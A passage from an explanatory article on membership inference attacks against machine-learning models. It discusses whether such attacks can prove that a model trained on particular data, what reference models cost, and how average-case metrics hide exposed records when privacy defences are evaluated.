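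Across 41 configurations, the rank correlation between the ratio and LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR was 0.78, and models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. The ratio works as a warning sign, but it is too coarse to compare similar models. The original CIFAR-100 models had a ratio of 10 but leaked more than the CIFAR-10 models, which had a ratio of 71. A low ratio can also mean the model has learned too little, so Jebreel and colleagues advise reading it alongside the test loss and accuracy.

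### Can an attack prove that a model trained on a record?

Several authors and publishers have sued AI developers over training data, and some researchers have proposed membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that it can't serve this purpose for large commercial models. The argument runs as follows:

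1. Convincing evidence has to show that the model's behaviour on the record would be unlikely if the model had not trained on it.
2. The accuser therefore needs the FPR for this record, which is the chance that the attack flags it after the developer trains on the same data without it.
3. That chance is taken over training runs, so estimating it requires models trained without the record.
4. The accuser does not know the rest of the data or the exact procedure, and could not afford to repeat the training anyway.

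One way around this is to run the attack on known non-members, such as articles published after the model's data cutoff. But newer articles also differ from older ones in ways other than membership.

An attack's FPR on other non-members can differ from its FPR on x, even if those non-members are perfectly comparable to x. Zhang and colleagues show this with an invented example. Suppose that a model trained without x has a loss on x of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, while its loss on every other non-member is always 1. An attack that flags any loss below 0.5 has an FPR of zero on the other non-members but 50% on x.

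Some researchers compare texts from just before the cutoff with texts from just after it. This makes the two groups more alike, but it only tests claims about texts from around that date. The developer may also have last collected data from the source of these texts much earlier, in which case none of the supposed members were in the training data.

A third approach compares a published text with versions that the author never published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and that a developer removed the books from a model's training data. The model would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the web has many other pages about Harry Potter. Publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model may train on what they write.

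A publisher can also get evidence of training without a reference model, by adding a random nine-digit number to an article and later comparing the model's loss on that number with its loss on the other 999,999,999 possibilities. The losses on the unused numbers show how difficult a random number is for that model. If the model is independent of the publisher's choice, the real number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being among the 1,000 lowest losses. But the publisher has to add the number before the developer collects the data, and other websites must not copy it.

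Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text, and the extraction of long, distinctive passages with short prompts. Successful extraction is convincing, but Hayes and colleagues' results show that it can miss members that LiRA detects.

### Whether reference models fill the gap

For a small model with a known recipe, OUT models provide the evidence Zhang and colleagues ask for, which is how models behave on a record they never trained on. The number needed depends on how small an FPR the accuser wants to demonstrate. If none of N OUT models scores as high as the target, the 95% upper confidence bound on the record's FPR is about 3/N. With 128 OUT models, the accuser can therefore show only that the FPR is below about 2.3%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

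Training 3,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers at six minutes each takes 12.5 days on one machine. Training 3,000 reference models for the billion-parameter language model of Hayes and colleagues would take about 840,000 GPU-hours, or $1.7 million at $2 an hour. For a frontier model, even one reference model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An accuser can use fewer reference models by fitting a normal curve to their scores, but the claimed FPR then depends on the tail of the curve, where nobody has observed any scores.

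The accuser also needs training data close to the target's. The developer has that data, but anyone with access to all of it can look the record up. Reference models are therefore most convincing when a lookup could most easily settle the question, unless someone suspects that the developer's list of training data is incomplete.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that methods such as Attack R, which control the FPR for each record, are unsuitable for pretraining data because they need at least one reference model.

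### One document or a collection

Even an almost ideal reference model is not enough to identify most single documents. Using one, Banaei and colleagues found only 3.8% of the members of OLMo 2 1B's training data at a false positive rate of 1%. Precision is then 79% if half the candidates are members, 17% if 5% are, and 0.8% if 0.2% are. The 0.2% case is close to the share of training positions that they replaced.

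They also applied a standard statistical procedure meant to keep the expected share of flags that are wrong at or below 5%. With plain subtraction, it flagged no documents, even when half the candidates were members. When they divided each document's score by an estimate of its noise, it flagged 54 of the 4,832 members on average, along with 3 non-members.

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for adding a false discovery rate guarantee to existing attacks. The guarantee limits the expected share of mistakes among all flagged records, which is different from the probability that a particular flagged record is a mistake.

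Claims about a collection of documents are more reliable than claims about a single document. In Banaei and colleagues' matched pairs, training on a document raised its log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token compared with its partner. The standard deviation was 0.031, so the effect on a single document is smaller than the usual variation. Averaging over 13 pairs reduces the standard error to about 0.009, which is enough to detect the effect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. Detecting the effect equally often takes 14 pairs with a reference model trained in a different random order, and 87 with the model from before the last training stage.

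The accuser also needs suitable non-members for comparison. arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted still gained 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 that came from training on a particular paper. Most of the inserted text was other arXiv papers, which probably made all such papers easier to predict. When they tested 13 papers the model had never seen against non-member posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials, and adding more papers would not fix this.

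Similar records cause mistakes about single documents too. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They describe how an investigator could use an attack in court to accuse a company of training on sensitive data, and how the company could discredit the evidence by showing how often the attack flags these non-members. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive score can't prove an individual copyright claim, since it may come from near-copies of the work. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) adds that people can deliberately plant text that causes false verdicts.

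These objections apply less to audits. Zhang and colleagues consider membership inference sound for testing privacy defences, where researchers control the data and can train models with and without a particular record.

### Exposed records that an average hides

An auditor with that access is more likely to underestimate leakage than to make false accusations. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which releases only a single bit revealing whether one particular person was in the training data. That person has no privacy, but in a test on 50,000 records, no attack's TPR could exceed its FPR by more than 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would look almost perfect.

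Real models show a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure LiRA's TPR on each image at a per-image FPR of 0.1%. The TPR was about 4% over the whole dataset but 99.9% for the most exposed image. If 1% of candidates were members, about 29% of flags would be correct at the average TPR, compared with 91% at that image's TPR.

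This qualifies the reassuring results of Jebreel and colleagues. Even with an average TPR of 2.7%, the attack could detect a few images almost every time, so the average can't show that a training recipe protects everyone.

Few auditors can train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 images with random wrong labels as stand-ins for the most exposed records, and included each one in the training data of 32 of 64 models. This gives 32,000 verdicts, half of them on non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows 16 false positives. The planted images were about as easy to detect as the most exposed real image. The 500 most exposed real images were a worse substitute, with a TPR of 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

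They used this method on five defences with no formal guarantee. For each defence, they chose planted images that it was likely to protect badly, and they adapted the attack where LiRA did not suit the defence. The TPR at 0.1% FPR was 2 to more than 50 times higher on the planted images than on random images.

The HAMP defense replaces the model's confidences with random ones that keep the labels in the same order. Against it, LiRA found only 2.1% of members. An attack that checked only whether the model labelled 18 altered copies of each sample correctly found almost three times as many.

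Another defence, SELENA, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data and then trains the released model on their predictions. For each record, it uses only predictions from models that did not train on that record. The TPR on mislabelled images was 13.8%, but it rose to 52.7% when a correctly labelled copy could also be in the training data, because the wrong label leaked through the copy.

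Aerni and colleagues compared the five defences with DP-SGD, which they ran with so little noise that its formal guarantee was practically meaningless. DP-SGD reached 91% accuracy on unseen images, and the TPR against it was still at least 5.5 times lower than against the defences with similar accuracy.

These tests cover one dataset, and each takes 64 training runs. An auditor could save most of that compute by using a weaker attack on random images, but might then choose the wrong defence. On random images, DFKD, which trains the released model only on synthetic images, looked like one of the most private of the five defences. On planted images, its TPR was 72.2%, the second highest.
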